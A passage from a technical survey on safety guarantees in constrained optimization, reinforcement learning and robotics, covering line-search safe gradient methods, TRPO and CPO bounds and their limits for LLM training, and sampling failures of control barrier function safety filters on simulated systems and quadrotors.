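Using the formula directly requires knowing L. Wang and Fazlyab avoid this with a backtracking line search. Their algorithm tries t = 1 and keeps multiplying t by a fixed fraction until the new point satisfies every constraint and lowers f by at least a set fraction of the decrease its slope predicts. The algorithm ensures feasibility by checking g at the new point, and L is needed only to prove that the search ends. That proof requires the w term, because without it the search can stall, as it does at (1, 0).

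The algorithm also estimates w, starting at 0.001 and raising it to half the fastest rate of change in ∇g observed so far. On the disc, where the curvature is constant, it finds w = 1 in one step. Underestimating w slows the algorithm but does not make it unsafe. Wang and Fazlyab prove that the smallest ‖u‖² found in k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so the method approaches a KKT point at the same rate as the continuous flow.

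They tested it by planning paths for four cars around three obstacles and one another, a problem with 320 variables and 2,320 constraints. SQP lowered the objective faster but slightly violated the constraints before it converged. The new method satisfied them at every iteration. It took 187 seconds on a laptop, or 49 seconds in a version that uses only the constraints close to their limits. The constraints apply to the cars' positions at 40 instants, so satisfying them doesn't guarantee that the cars stay safe between those instants.

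### Estimated constraints in reinforcement learning

Testing trial points is much less attractive in reinforcement learning, because the constraint is on the expected cost of a policy, and estimating that cost usually means running the policy. A line search would then have to run unsafe policies to reject them.

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) instead sets the step size by formula. Its robust safe gradient flow has the same quadratic term, and its step size t must satisfy the same two limits, t < 1/α and t < 2w/L for every constraint. The algorithm estimates the costs and their gradients from episodes, which are complete trial runs of a policy.

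An estimate ĝ of the cost can be wrong, so the theorem needs some slack. If ĝ ≤ 0, the slack is

M = [(1 − αt)|ĝ| + t(w − Lt/2)‖u‖²] / (1 + t‖u‖).

The numerator is the distance between the new cost and zero that the earlier proof guarantees. If the errors in the cost and in its gradient are both at most M, their effect on the new cost can't exceed that distance, so the new policy is safe.

The remaining question is how many episodes make the errors that small. Suppose that one episode's total cost never exceeds φ in absolute value, that each entry of its gradient estimate never exceeds ψ, and that the policy has d parameters. If all N episodes come from the current policy, the theorem requires

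N ≥ (2φ²/M²) ln(2/δ) and N ≥ (2dψ²/M²) ln(2d/δ).

Each constraint then holds after the update with probability at least 1 − 2δ. All q constraints hold after every one of H updates with probability at least 1 − 2qHδ.

With costs of at most 1 per time step and the 50-step horizon and discount factor of 0.98 that Mestres and colleagues use in their navigation test, φ is about 32. If M = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first condition alone then requires about 760,000 episodes per update, whereas the test used 100. To be 95% sure of all 1,500 updates under one constraint, δ must fall to about 0.000017, which only about triples that number. A small slack can increase it far more. When the best policy lies on the edge of the safe set, ĝ and u both approach zero near that policy, so M does too, and the required number of episodes grows without limit.

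The algorithm can also reuse episodes from earlier policies, weighting each one by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce the same actions. This weight is a product of one probability ratio per time step, so it can become enormous. If every action has a probability of at least 0.1, the theorem's general bound on the weight over 51 steps is 10⁵¹. A second bound is much tighter when the old and new parameters are close.

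In the navigation test, a simulated robot crosses a 10-by-10 area with obstacles. Over five random seeds, the algorithm outperformed constrained policy optimization (CPO), a trust-region method, and either stayed safe throughout training or recovered from an unsafe start. The settings were t = 0.1, α = 9 and w = 0.5, which satisfy the step condition only if L is below 10. In the cart-pole test, a cart must balance a pole without hitting a wall. Training used 300 iterations of 30 episodes. All methods kept the average cost within its limit, and the new algorithm again earned more reward than CPO.

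The variant that performed best in both tests clips the weights on reused episodes to between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping reduces noise but biases the estimates, so the theorem, which assumes unbiased estimates, doesn't cover this variant. In the navigation test, reusing old episodes without clipping worked about as well as using only new ones.

The earlier *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) covers a single constraint and uses only episodes from the current policy. In its navigation test, 99.96% of the policies during training were safe, compared with 99.88% for CPO. Violations stayed below 0.4% with 10 episodes per update, and there were none with 400. According to the paper, its bound on the number of episodes may be conservative. These percentages count a policy as safe if its estimated cost is at most zero, so a policy with a slightly positive true cost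 can pass.

The same paper suggests increasing the number of episodes until the bound holds. This needs care because the bound depends on estimates from those same episodes. The probability 1 − 2δ applies to a batch size fixed in advance, and checking repeatedly makes it more likely that a misleading estimate will pass.

### Primal–dual learning

Primal–dual methods, a more common approach, penalize constraint violations through the Lagrangian, f(x) + λg(x), where λ ≥ 0 is the weight on the constraint. They use gradient descent on x and gradient ascent on λ, so λ rises while the constraint is violated and falls while it holds with slack.

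With one binding constraint, the update in Mestres and colleagues' earlier paper moves against ∇f plus a multiple of ∇g, as a primal–dual update does. It recalculates the multiple at every step so that the next policy is feasible. A primal–dual method builds up the multiple gradually, so some violation is inevitable if the multiple starts too low. In the earlier paper's navigation test, 27% or 85% of the primal–dual method's policies were safe, depending on the multiple's starting value.

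For primal–dual learning, even the continuous flow has no safety guarantee during training. On the disc, a flow that starts at (1, 0) with λ = 0 moves straight down and leaves the disc at once. At time 0.5, g is about 0.23 while λ has reached only about 0.04. Smaller steps would only follow this path more accurately.

Finite steps bring a further problem, which is easiest to see in the game xy. One player chooses x to make the product small, and the other chooses y to make it large. This is also the Lagrangian for the constraint x = 0 when there is nothing else to minimize, with y as the price. (The price of an equality constraint can be negative.) The solution is (0, 0), and the flow is

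ẋ = −y, ẏ = x.

The squared distance from the solution, x² + y², changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the flow circles the solution forever at a constant distance.

If both players take a step of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The squared distance becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). After 100 steps of 0.1, the players are 1.64 times as far from the solution as when they started. Covering the same time with 1,000 steps of 0.01 reduces the factor to 1.05, but the distance still grows without limit if play continues. If the second player instead responds to the first player's new x, the distance stays bounded for η below 2, though it still doesn't go to zero.

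### The average policy and the last one

Many theorems about such methods concern an average over training. In the game, each step changes y by η times the current x, so the x values over K steps add up to (y_K − y_0)/η. Their average is (y_K − y_0)/(ηK), which is small if y hasn't moved far. After 100 steps from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the average position is 0.26 from the solution, but the last position is 1.64 away.

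More training doesn't close this gap. A standard choice is to plan for K steps and set η = 1/√K, which for 100 steps is 0.1. The average then comes within 2.65/√K of the solution, so it converges as K grows. But the last position is (1 + 1/K)^(K/2) times as far from the solution as the start, and this factor approaches √e, or about 1.65.

For policies, an average guarantee usually bounds the mean cost of all K policies produced during training. Suppose half of them have a cost 5 above the limit and the other half 5 below. The mean meets the limit exactly, but the last policy may be one of the unsafe ones. If a system saves all K policies and picks one at random for each episode, the guarantee bounds only its expected cost. Averaging the policies' network parameters doesn't preserve this guarantee, because the cost is generally a nonconvex function of the parameters, so the averaged network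 can have a higher cost than any of the originals.

A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy itself, but researchers usually have to change the algorithm to get one. One option is regularization, which adds a term (τ/2)(x² − y²) that pulls both players toward zero. Each step then multiplies their distance from zero by √((1 − ητ)² + η²), which is below 1 if η < 2τ/(1 + τ²). With η = τ = 0.1, the distance shrinks to 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps. In most problems regularization also moves the solution, so τ has to be small, and a small τ forces small steps. Another option, the extragradient method, takes a trial step and then updates from the original point using the gradients at the trial point. In this game it converges for η below 1, and with η = 0.1 it also reaches 0.61 in 100 steps.

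Reinforcement learning adds further requirements. Mestres and colleagues describe one primal–dual scheme that provably reaches the best policy, but only when there are finitely many states and actions and the transition function is of a special type. Another scheme handles continuous states and actions but must solve a whole unconstrained learning problem at every iteration.

Their own algorithm has a last-iterate theorem too. The policies converge with probability 1 to the set of KKT points if the step sizes shrink to zero but add up to infinity and the estimation error vanishes. In practice, making the error vanish requires more and more episodes per update. Their navigation test instead kept the step size at 0.1 and the number of new episodes at 100 per update.

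## Policy-improvement bounds and the step they permit

Trust-region methods such as CPO avoid running unsafe trial policies by predicting a new policy's reward and cost from episodes the old policy has already produced. The prediction is accurate only to first order. The theorems behind these methods bound its error, but the bounds are useful only for steps much smaller than the ones people take.

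### What old data predict about a new policy

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, meaning the sum of its rewards with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. (In this setting γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.) Let V(s) be the return that the old policy π can expect from state s. The advantage of an action a is the amount by which taking it once, and following π afterward, beats V(s). On average over the next state s′, it is

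A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward.

Now run a new policy π′ and add up the discounted advantages of its actions. The first step adds γV(s₁) and the second subtracts it, and so on, so every V cancels except V(s₀). The rewards that remain add up to the new policy's return, which gives

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …].

This is the performance-difference identity, which *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) takes from a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford. It is exact for any two policies, but it averages over the states that the new policy visits, which are unknown until that policy is run. The surrogate therefore averages over the states that the old policy visited, while still using the new policy's action probabilities.

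Suppose a robot hits a door frame only if it approaches too fast and then brakes late. The old policy makes each mistake with probability 0.1, so it collides with probability 0.01. An update raises both probabilities to 0.2. From the old data, the extra speeding seems to add 0.1 × 0.1 and the extra late braking another 0.1 × 0.1, so the surrogate predicts 0.03. The true probability is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The missing 0.01 is the product of the two changes. The surrogate misses it because late braking causes a collision only after a fast approach, and the old data contain fewer fast approaches than the new policy will make.

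Schulman and colleagues' trust region policy optimization (TRPO) rests on a bound for this error. Their proof runs both policies with the same random numbers, arranged so that they choose different actions as rarely as possible. If α is the largest total variation between the policies in any state, they disagree at each step with probability at most α. They have disagreed before step t with probability at most tα, and only then can their states differ. Within a state, the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2αξ in size, where ξ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. Using the wrong states therefore changes the expected advantage at step t by at most 2 × 2αξ × tα. Discounting these errors and adding them up gives

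J(π′) − J(π) ≥ surrogate gain − 4ξγα²/(1 − γ)².

### A penalty larger than any return

In their robot locomotion experiments, Schulman and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01. If that limit held in every state, Pinsker's inequality would give α² ≤ 0.005, and the penalty could reach 198ξ. For rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. So unless ξ is small, the bound is true but excludes no possible outcome.

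*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states the same bound with 2 in place of 4, which lowers the penalty to 99ξ. The smaller constant is not valid in general. Suppose the old policy enters room A or room B with equal probability, then wins or loses ξ with equal probability in either room. The new policy adds α to each of three probabilities: entering room A, losing when in room A, and winning when in room B. The surrogate predicts no change, but the return falls by exactly 4ξγα². This drop exceeds the smaller penalty whenever γ is below about 0.29.

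Even with the smaller constant, keeping the penalty near 1 when ξ = 1 requires a KL divergence of about 0.0001. The original constant requires about 0.00005, which is 1/200 of the limit used in the experiments.

The bound also restricts which updates can be certified as improvements. The surrogate gain is at most 2αξ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the penalty only when α is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), or about 0.005, but a KL limit of 0.01 permits α up to 0.07. The largest improvement the bound can certify in one update is ξ/(4γ), about a quarter of ξ.

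Updates with a KL divergence of 0.01 may still improve a policy. The proof assumes that every disagreement between the old and new policies reduces performance as much as possible, and Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO usually improved the policy steadily with little tuning.

### The bound on constraint violations

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the same reasoning to safety costs. CPO chooses the policy with the highest surrogate reward, subject to two conditions: its surrogate cost must not exceed the limit d, and its average KL divergence from the old policy must not exceed δ. If the old policy meets both conditions, the true expected cost of the new one satisfies

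J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy, in absolute value, in any state.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the new policy can exceed its cost limit by up to 1,400ε_C. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous once ε_C passes about 0.07. To hold the possible excess to 1 when ε_C = 1, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

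This figure is so much smaller than TRPO's because CPO limits only the average divergence. An average of 0.01 lets the policy change drastically in a state it visits once in a thousand steps, where the KL divergence could be 10. States close to an accident are often this rare. If the KL divergence were at most 0.01 in every state, ε_C would be at most 0.14 times the largest cost advantage, and the excess would again be at most 198 times that advantage.

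Even a tight bound of this form would cover only the expected total cost. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that CPO doesn't ensure safety at each step, and they instead limit the worst cost along an episode with a chosen probability. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, constrain the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit. They use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only a mean and a variance. For example, if costs average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, at most 10% of episodes can cost 25 or more. Tangri and Calliess's bound on violations during training contains the same factor √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², so it also loosens as γ approaches 1. They note that, like CPO's, it leaves out the error from estimating costs and advantages.

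### What the programs replace

Achiam and colleagues describe an update that provably improves the reward and satisfies the constraints at every step, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice. CPO and TRPO approximate such updates.

| Version with the guarantee | What the program does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a coefficient from the theorem | Limit δ on the divergence, chosen by the user | The coefficient makes steps tiny |
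| Largest divergence over all states (TRPO) | Average over sampled states | One constraint per state is too many |
| Surrogate reward and cost | Their tangents in the network's parameters (with a quadratic for KL) | The exact problem is too expensive for large networks |
| Exact solution | Approximate direction, then a line search | The approximations may break the conditions |
| Exact advantages and costs | Estimates from a batch of episodes | Nobody knows the true values |

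The first replacement, of the penalty with a fixed trust region, removes the guarantee of improvement because the region can contain policies for which the penalty exceeds the gain. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) gives a further practical reason for replacing the penalty, which is that no single coefficient works well across different problems, or even throughout one training run.

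Schulman and colleagues offer some evidence for the second substitution. On a cart-pole task, the only one small enough for them to enforce the maximum, the version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly than the version with the average. They conclude that the two constraints have a similar effect. This supports using the average for training, but learning curves can't show that rare states stayed within the limit. The substitution is still common. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the worst-case bound for language models, then replaces its maximum with a batch average to make the problem tractable.

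The third replacement is a second linearization. The surrogate is already a first-order approximation to the true cost, and CPO then linearizes the surrogate in the network's parameters. The line search can correct only the second approximation, because it shortens the step until the estimated surrogate cost and the estimated divergence meet their limits. Wang and Fazlyab's line search evaluates the actual constraint instead. In the door example, CPO's line search would accept the step under a collision limit of 0.035 because the surrogate gives 0.03, but the robot would then collide with probability 0.04. The search is still useful, since Schulman and colleagues found that without it TRPO occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

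CPO has two more safeguards. If no policy within the trust region appears to satisfy the linearized constraint, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also create a margin by adding a term to the cost for the predicted probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. In their simulations, this term almost completely compensated for the approximation errors, but it comes from a learned model and no theorem sets its size.

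### Responses of thousands of tokens

When training language models, an episode is usually one response. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and a single reward arrives at the end. Developers generally don't discount this reward, because an answer's correctness may depend on its last token. Without discounting, γ = 1 and the penalty in the TRPO bound is infinite. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, prove that the theorem's trust region then contains only the old policy. They keep a trust region but make its radius a tunable setting, which the original guarantee does not cover.

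A bound for responses of at most T tokens avoids the infinity. Let ρ_t be the new policy's probability for token t divided by the old policy's. The probability of the whole response changes by the product of these ratios, which for two tokens means

ρ₁ρ₂ − 1 = (ρ₁ − 1) + (ρ₂ − 1) + (ρ₁ − 1)(ρ₂ − 1).

The surrogate keeps the first two terms and drops the third, as in the earlier example of two mistakes at the door. A response of 4,096 tokens contains about 8.4 million pairs of tokens. For a response of T tokens with rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate's error is at most 2T(T − 1)α², where α is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies at any token.

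Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate this classical bound for T = 4,096 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at every token. The result is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1.

Qi and colleagues derive the same quadratic bound and add one based on average divergence. If D̄ is the total variation summed over the tokens of an average response, and rewards are at most 1 in size, the error is at most 4D̄. They describe this second bound as tighter for long responses, but it can never be used to prove an improvement. The average size of ρ_t − 1 is twice the total variation at token t, so the surrogate gain is at most 2D̄, half the penalty of 4D̄. The bound can still be used to limit how much worse a policy gets.

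Treating turns rather than tokens as actions barely reduces the penalty in the worst case. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats each agent turn as one action, and its penalty still grows with the square of the number of turns. For 20 turns and advantages of at most 1, the penalty is 760 times the square of the per-turn divergence. But if 4,096 tokens are divided evenly among the turns, the divergence of a turn can be about 205 times that of a token. The penalty is then about 32 million times the square of the per-token divergence, compared with 33.5 million in the classical bound. The turn-level bound also includes a term for errors in estimated state values, which TRPO's theorem omits.

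### Tighter bounds for long responses

The error at each token is at most twice the product of the new policy's expected advantage, which is at most 2α, and the shift in context, which is the total variation between the texts the two policies would have written up to that point. In the classical proof, the bound on this shift grows by α with every token, even past 1, the largest value total variation can take. Capping the bound at 1 already lowers 1,677 to 114.

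Li, Liu and colleagues improve on this by using KL divergence to measure the shift. KL divergences add up along a response, and Pinsker's inequality takes a single square root of the total, so the shift grows with the square root of length. One can also use the divergence between distributions over complete responses, which limits the shift at every token. Let δ be the largest KL divergence at any token, D the average KL divergence summed over a response, and S the total variation between the two policies' distributions over complete responses.

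The example sets δ = 0.0001, D = 0.01, α = 0.005 and S = 0.05. The table's last column gives the condition under which the bound is below 1 at 4,096 tokens.

| Bound | Formula | Value in the example | Condition for a value below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 | δ < 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Square-root growth | (4/3)T^(3/2)δ | 35.0 | δ < 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Whole response, KL | 2T√(δD) | 8.2 | δD < 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
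| Whole response, total variation | 4TαS | 4.1 | αS < 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Another bound uses the average divergence at each position and gives more weight to early tokens, since more text follows them. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly sets stricter limits on early tokens and adds a budget for the change accumulated so far.

To certify an improvement in this example, the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 in a reward that can't exceed 1, although Li, Liu and colleagues call their guarantees non-vacuous and 4.1 is about 400 times smaller than 1,677. To bring the required gain below 1 with the KL version, δ and D would both have to be about 8.2 times smaller, at roughly 0.000012 and 0.0012. With the total-variation version, halving the original α and S is not quite enough, but α = 0.0024 and S = 0.024 would give 0.94.

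A bound of 0.94 is still of little use for ordinary updates. If an update is expected to raise accuracy by one percentage point, the error must be below 0.01, which requires αS below 6.1 × 10⁻⁷.

S alone is more informative for safety. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies' expected rewards can't differ by more than the total variation between their responses. In the example, the new policy's expected reward can therefore be at most 0.05 lower than the old one's. This bound rules out a collapse without needing a surrogate, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

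### Masking whole responses

In language-model training, the two policies can differ even before the first update. One program usually generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and they round numbers differently. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, a rounding difference can change which parts are active. Li, Liu and colleagues give an example in which one program assigns a token a probability of 0.9 and the other about 0.001. Reducing the step size doesn't remove this difference.

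Trust Region Masking compares the two programs' probabilities over the full vocabulary at every token of a sampled response. If the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any token, the whole response contributes nothing to the update. A second version instead limits the average divergence over the response, and a third applies both limits.

Masking doesn't bring the policies closer, so it can't restore a guarantee that has failed. The theorem requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context that the old policy could reach. The mask never rejects anything if this condition holds, and the bound doesn't apply if it fails. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and present masking as a way to check the assumption and discard unreliable gradients. They recommend an acceptance rate above 70% as a diagnostic, although strictly a single rejected response refutes the assumption.

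The paper also proves a bound that doesn't need the assumption. This bound takes the gain predicted by the surrogate and subtracts S, along with the share of rejected responses and a limit on the error among accepted responses. If 30% are rejected, the predicted gain must exceed 0.3 to guarantee any improvement, before the other two terms are subtracted. The error term can be much larger. Even if every token's ratio stays within about 0.1% of 1, one factor in that term can reach 59 at the start of a 4,096-token response.

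The mask also favors short responses. If each token has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a 100-token response passes about 90% of the time, but a 4,096-token response passes less than 2% of the time. The paper proposes weighted averages that reduce this bias.

One experiment tested masking by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight language model, on mathematics problems, with separate programs for generation and training. The test problems came from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. With ratio clipping, the usual safeguard on individual tokens, the gap between the two programs' probabilities widened and the score worsened. Masking kept the gap bounded and the score rising when it limited either the maximum KL divergence to 0.05 or the average to 0.001. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together.

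These results are evidence that masking stabilizes training, but the theorem can't explain them. For a response of 4,096 tokens, a maximum of 0.05 is about 17,000 times the value at which the square-root bound falls below 1. Even if every reachable context met that limit, the bound would be about 2,600.

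## Simulation and quadrotor tests of safety filters

The barrier theorem no longer applies when a command is held between updates, but a filter that updates often enough might still keep a robot safe. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, by Lukas Brunke, Siqi Zhou, Mingxuan Che and Angela Schoellig, tests this in simulation and on a small quadrotor. A follow-up by Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2025), *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions*, analyzes the failures in those tests and adds a repair. The failures begin at states where the command has no immediate effect on the barrier.

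### Where the filter accepts any command

The relative degree of a barrier h is the number of times one must differentiate h with respect to time before the command appears. For a barrier that depends only on position, the relative degree is 1 if the command sets velocity and 2 if it sets acceleration. The basic filter restricts ḣ, so it needs a relative degree of 1 at every state.

Consider a robot with position x, velocity v and acceleration u, where u is the command. Control engineers call this system a double integrator. Brunke and colleagues simulate it with the barrier

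h = 1 − x² − 2v²,

so the safe set is an ellipse in the plane of position and velocity. Its rate of change is

ḣ = −2xv − 4vu.

The relative degree is 1 wherever the robot is moving, but at v = 0 the command disappears from the filter's condition. With γ(h) = 2h, the condition becomes 0 ≥ −2h, which is true everywhere in the safe set. The filter therefore allows any command when the robot is at rest, even at x = −1, on the edge of the set.

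If the computer holds u for an interval Δ from that point, the robot reaches x = −1 + uΔ²/2 with velocity uΔ, and

h = Δ²(u − 2u²) − Δ⁴u²/4.

Every negative u makes h negative, however short the interval. For u = −1, h is about −0.03 when Δ = 0.1 and −0.0003 when Δ = 0.01, so faster sampling shrinks the violation without preventing it. Commands above about 0.5 also take the robot out of the set, because they give it more speed than the ellipse allows so close to its tip.

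Adding a margin to the condition doesn't help. The condition at rest would become 0 ≥ −2h + margin, which is false near the edge for every command, so the filter would have no solution. The next-state condition of Tan and colleagues rejects u = −1, because the command always affects the predicted value of h. But the best command at the tip raises h by only about Δ²/8, while their buffer for safety between samples is proportional to Δ, so this h can't satisfy the buffered condition either.

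States like this are common. Brunke and colleagues argue that if g is constant and the safe set is bounded with a smooth boundary, the boundary contains at least one point where the filter is inactive. The argument applies only to systems with fewer independent commands than state variables. In these systems, there is at least one direction in which no command can push directly, such as position in the example. At the point of the set farthest in that direction, the gradient of h points the same way, so the command can't change h to first order. The earlier robot on a track has one state variable and one command, its velocity, so the argument doesn't apply, and its filter works at both ends of the track.

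### Why faster sampling only delays the failure

In continuous time, the filter handles the double integrator well. If the policy always proposes u = −1 and the robot is approaching the left tip at speed s, the lowest command the filter allows is about (1 − h/s)/2. This brings the robot gently to rest, with s and h nearly equal and both shrinking as e^(−2t).

With a sampling interval Δ, each update multiplies a small deviation of s from h by about

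1 − Δ/(2s).

This is the factor 1 − ηa from gradient descent, with curvature a = 1/(2s), which grows without limit as the robot slows down. Once s falls below Δ/4, deviations grow instead of shrinking. The speed eventually crosses zero, the filter accepts −1, and h drops by about 3Δ². Since s shrinks as e^(−2t), sampling ten times as fast delays this instability by only about 1.15 seconds.

Outside the set, the filter overcorrects. If h = −0.001 and the robot is still moving outward at 0.0002, the condition requires u to be at least 3. If the robot is moving back inward at that speed, the condition requires u to be −2 or lower, because braking is then the quickest way to raise h. The filter therefore opposes the robot's return, and the command switches rapidly between positive and negative values, which engineers call chattering.

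The 2024 paper by Brunke and colleagues shows this in a model identified from quadrotor data:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −0.09x₁ + 0.10x₂ + 18.09u.

The barrier is h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂², so the filter is again inactive wherever x₂ = 0. The simulation started well inside the safe set, at (0.5, −0.1), and ran for 15 seconds with updates every 0.001 seconds. The policy proposed a constant command of −0.1. Near x₂ = 0, the filtered command began to chatter, ranging from −3.20 to 2.04 and reaching 32 times the size of the proposed command, and the system left the safe set.

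In the 2025 article, the double integrator left its ellipse even with 10,000 updates a second. Both simulations used exact models, so sensor noise and modeling error can't explain the violations.

### Four repairs

The 2024 paper proposes three repairs. The first adds a penalty to the filter's objective, which becomes

½(u − u_policy)² + (r/2)(u − u_safe)²/(L_g h)².

Here L_g h is the coefficient of u in ḣ, u_safe is a command from a known safe backup policy, and r is a chosen weight. In the simulated model, L_g h is about −145x₂. With r = 1 and u_safe = 0, the proposed command of −0.1 passes almost unchanged at a speed of 0.1, but at a speed of 0.001 the new objective is minimized at about −0.002. The engineer has to supply a backup policy that is safe in these states and can move the system out of them. Otherwise, the system may follow the backup policy forever.

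The second repair rotates the ellipse, by 30 degrees in the tests. This moves the line on which the filter is inactive, so the robot crosses it while still far from the edge, where the proposed command does no harm. The rotated function may no longer be a valid barrier, so the engineer must check it again.

The third replaces the ellipse with a polygon, using one barrier per side. A straight side has the same slope everywhere, so the engineer can choose sides for which the command always has an effect. However, the polygon leaves out a large part of the original set.

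The 2025 article replaces the single ellipse with the overlap of two larger ellipses, centered at velocities of about −1.3 and 1.3. Each barrier is inactive only at its own central velocity, and the overlap includes neither velocity because speeds there stay below 0.7. When the system is at rest near the left tip, one of the barriers now rules out negative commands. The overlap covers about four-fifths of the original ellipse's area.

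With the command no longer jumping, the article can also bound the sampling interval. It enforces each barrier with a small reserve d, and requires

Δ ≤ (1/L) ln(1 + LE), where E = −γ(−d)/(KGB).

K, G and B have the same roles as in the bound by Bahati and colleagues, and L limits how fast the system's motion changes with its state. For small L, the formula reduces to their bound, Δ ≤ E. The formula gives no useful result for a single ellipse, because chattering makes K, which measures how sharply the command reacts to the state, too large for any feasible reserve.

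At 10,000 updates a second, the two barriers needed reserves of only 0.0002 and 0.0007, and the simulated system stayed safe without chattering. At 100 updates a second, the filter had no solution with the required reserves. Brunke and colleagues then ran the filter at that rate with no reserve. The guarantee no longer held, but the system behaved almost as before and did not fail.

### Quadrotor flights

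The first flights used a Crazyflie 2.1, a 33-gram quadrotor, restricted to vertical motion. The safe set allowed heights from about 0.25 to 2 meters and vertical speeds of up to 0.5 meters per second. The drone hovered at about 1.25 meters until the policy cut thrust by 5% of the drone's weight, making it sink toward the floor. With the plain filter, the thrust correction swung between −14% and +37% of the drone's weight, and the drone left the safe set.

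The paper gives the sampling interval for these flights as 0.167 seconds, which may be a misprint for 0.0167. A +37% correction held for 0.167 seconds would change the drone's speed by 0.6 meters per second, more than the highest speed in the safe set. The 2025 flights ran at 60 updates a second, or one every 0.0167 seconds.

In those later flights, a quadrotor that could also pitch and move sideways followed an unsafe path. It oscillated and left the safe set with one barrier but stayed inside with two, even though both versions put the lowest permitted height at about 33 centimeters. The article reports no reserve for these flights, so its bound on the sampling interval doesn't explain why the two-barrier version succeeded.

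| Filter | Simulation | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| One ellipse, no repair | Chattered and left the set | Chattered and left the set |
| Penalty term | No chattering, stayed inside | Slight chattering (−0.16% to +2% of weight), stayed inside |
| Rotated ellipse | No chattering, stayed inside | No chattering, stayed inside |
| Polygon | No chattering, stayed inside | No chattering, briefly left the polygon but not the original set |
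| Two overlapping ellipses | No chattering, stayed inside | Stayed inside |

The 2024 paper lists the long sampling interval and differences between the drone and its model as possible causes of the polygon's brief violation. None of the flights varied the sampling rate alone, so the same ambiguity affects them all. Both papers plot the violations but don't report their depths, and they show only one trajectory per method, so it's unclear from the flights how severe or repeatable the failures are.

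The tests show that fast sampling alone does not restore the guarantee. They give little evidence of how often filters fail elsewhere, because each policy steadily pushed the system toward a point where the filter was inactive. A robot that only passes such a point, or whose policy brakes near the edge of its safe set, may never leave the set.

### Other robots and other sampling rates

The 2024 paper acknowledges many successful uses of continuous-time filters on real robots, including an arm that prepares food, especially with short sampling intervals. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a filter running 250 times a second guided a quadrotor around obstacles in three flights, and the barrier stayed positive throughout. *SQ-CBF* (2026) reports two experiments with a remotely operated robot arm, each successful in all ten trials.

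On some robots the barrier became slightly negative, but a physical margin prevented a collision. A drone in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) came within 25 centimeters of an obstacle, violating the barrier's 35-centimeter limit, but did not hit it because the drone's radius was only 22 centimeters. A ground robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) completed all ten of its courses with filters running 200 times a second, despite occasional negative values. That paper suggests model errors or sensor noise as the cause, and *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly attributes small violations to model errors and changing observations. Sampling may also have contributed in both cases. The number of trials was also small, and ten successes out of ten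 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, varied the sampling interval, though only in simulation. A car moving at 0.3 meters per second crossed an area with four obstacles, which its controller ignored. The plain filter took over only when the car reached the region from which it could no longer be sure of avoiding a collision. An improved filter took over if the car could reach that region within one interval. Each setting had 100 runs. The depths in the table are medians, over the failed runs, of how far the car went into an obstacle or wall.

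| Interval | Safe runs, plain filter | Depth, plain filter | Safe runs, improved filter | Depth, improved filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 15.7 mm | 67 | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 27.8 mm | 82 | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 35.7 mm | 85 | 16.3 mm |
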